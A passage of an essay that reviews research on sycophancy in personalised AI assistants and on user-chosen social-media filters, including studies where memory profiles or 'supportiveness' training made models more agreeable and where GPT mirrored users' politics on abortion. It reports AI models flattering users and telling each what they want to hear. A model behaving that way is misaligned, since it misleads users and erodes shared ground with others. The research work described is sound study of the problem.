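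*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with real users' conversations. The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared models' personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Since some models barely change, developers can probably offer memory without much extra flattery.

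The extra agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents its user better. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at questions on which a profile made models sycophantic. On 58% of them, at least three-quarters of the profiles had that effect, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. So the models had mostly become more agreeable in general, and someone who wants an assistant that understands her religion may just get one that contradicts her less.

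Users who ask for a value instead of for agreement may still get a sycophantic model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small model trained on them agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and when they picked values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. But supportiveness is a quality that a user might choose from a library.

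### One question, different answers

Assistants can also adapt to a user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it about unrelated topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' assistants. Each fictional user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

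| System | Response to the question on abortion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took a position that mirrored each user's politics |
| Google's Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without siding with them, and almost nobody else |
| xAI's Grok | Agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers |

All six models agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion did so even though they were able to agree. Five of the six gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism.

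GPT's behaviour shows how a unified model can erode common ground even when no one chooses a filter. Two neighbours who disagree about abortion can ask the same assistant about it, each hear their own view, and conclude that a neutral source agrees with them. OpenAI's own rulebook is meant to prevent this kind of drift.

### Whether people prefer agreement

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model, which either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than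 people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

The neutral version was probably colder than an ordinary assistant, because a second step removed affirming language. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a model with its default manner. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss contested policies with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. The table shows how three of the versions performed in tests without human participants.

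| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy under repeated challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default, so a company that made its assistant more accurate in this way might lose some approval. Making it more flattering would gain the company nothing on these measures, since people rated the strongly agreeable version no higher than the default.

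Other ratings suggest a similarly modest preference for agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences between answers. In two, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 9 and 11 percentage points. In the third, the five-country Community Alignment dataset, the difference was 1.5 points. When the user had made a false moral claim, Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, while voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable one by 23 points. How much flattery a model learns may therefore depend on whom a developer asks for ratings and how.

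People can also like an assistant without benefiting from it. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with the agreeable one became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm.

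The political effects look even smaller. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, although the accuracy-first one was more likely than the default to reduce their confidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because many people avoid politics when they can. But that chatbot had to overcome resistance, whereas an agreeable assistant can affect debate just by leaving people as sure as they were.

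### Effects on people who did not choose

A filter can affect people who never installed it, because it may change how its user behaves. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) randomly hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less toxicity also posted less of it, which benefited their readers. The people whose feeds were filtered also spent less time on the platforms, which gives a company that sells advertising a reason not to offer such a filter. Piccardi and Brady found no significant change in how much people posted, but that doesn't rule out a change in tone.

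Filters might also harm people who don't use them. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who read a threat against the shopkeeper would normally object to it. If 20 of those 30 hide hostile posts, only 10 are left to object, and the other readers may think most people approve. Measuring only the effect on the 20, who have a more pleasant feed, would make the filter look like a success even though the shopkeeper has fewer defenders.

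An agreeable assistant can do similar harm in private. Naveed and Fain cite research in which sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the quarrel had no say in the choice of assistant.

### What a trial of choice would have to measure

Trials that assign people to feeds can't predict what would happen if users chose their own. Suppose a bridging feed narrows the gap in warmth toward the two parties by 1.5 points for anyone who uses it, so a trial that assigned people to it would show an improvement. Suppose also that an outrage feed widens the gap by 2 points. If 10% of users pick the bridging feed, 20% pick the outrage feed and the rest change nothing, the average gap grows by 0.25 points.

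In a better trial, researchers would first ask everyone which feed they would choose. They would then randomly give some people a free choice, assign others to a particular feed, and leave the rest on the default. This would let them compare people who wanted the bridging feed and got it with people who wanted it and did not. Some participants should also get the feed they named without being told, because being offered a choice can change how people rate what they see. The researchers would have to follow everyone they offered a choice, including people who ignored the offer or switched back after a week.

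Such a trial would need to be very large. If only 10% of people take up a feed, its average effect on everyone offered it is a tenth of its effect on those who use it, and detecting an effect a tenth as big takes about 100 times as many people. Matching the precision of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would take almost a million participants. Researchers would need far fewer if they recruited only people who already want a different feed, but the results would apply only to people like them.

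Researchers could study effects on others by offering the feeds to 10% of users in some towns and 50% in others, then surveying residents who got no offer. They would need to measure how much hostility those residents see, how they feel about the other side, and how many stories two neighbours have both read. In a trial of assistants, researchers should record whether users catch their own mistakes as well as how much they like the answers. They should also survey the friends and partners whom users ask the assistant about.
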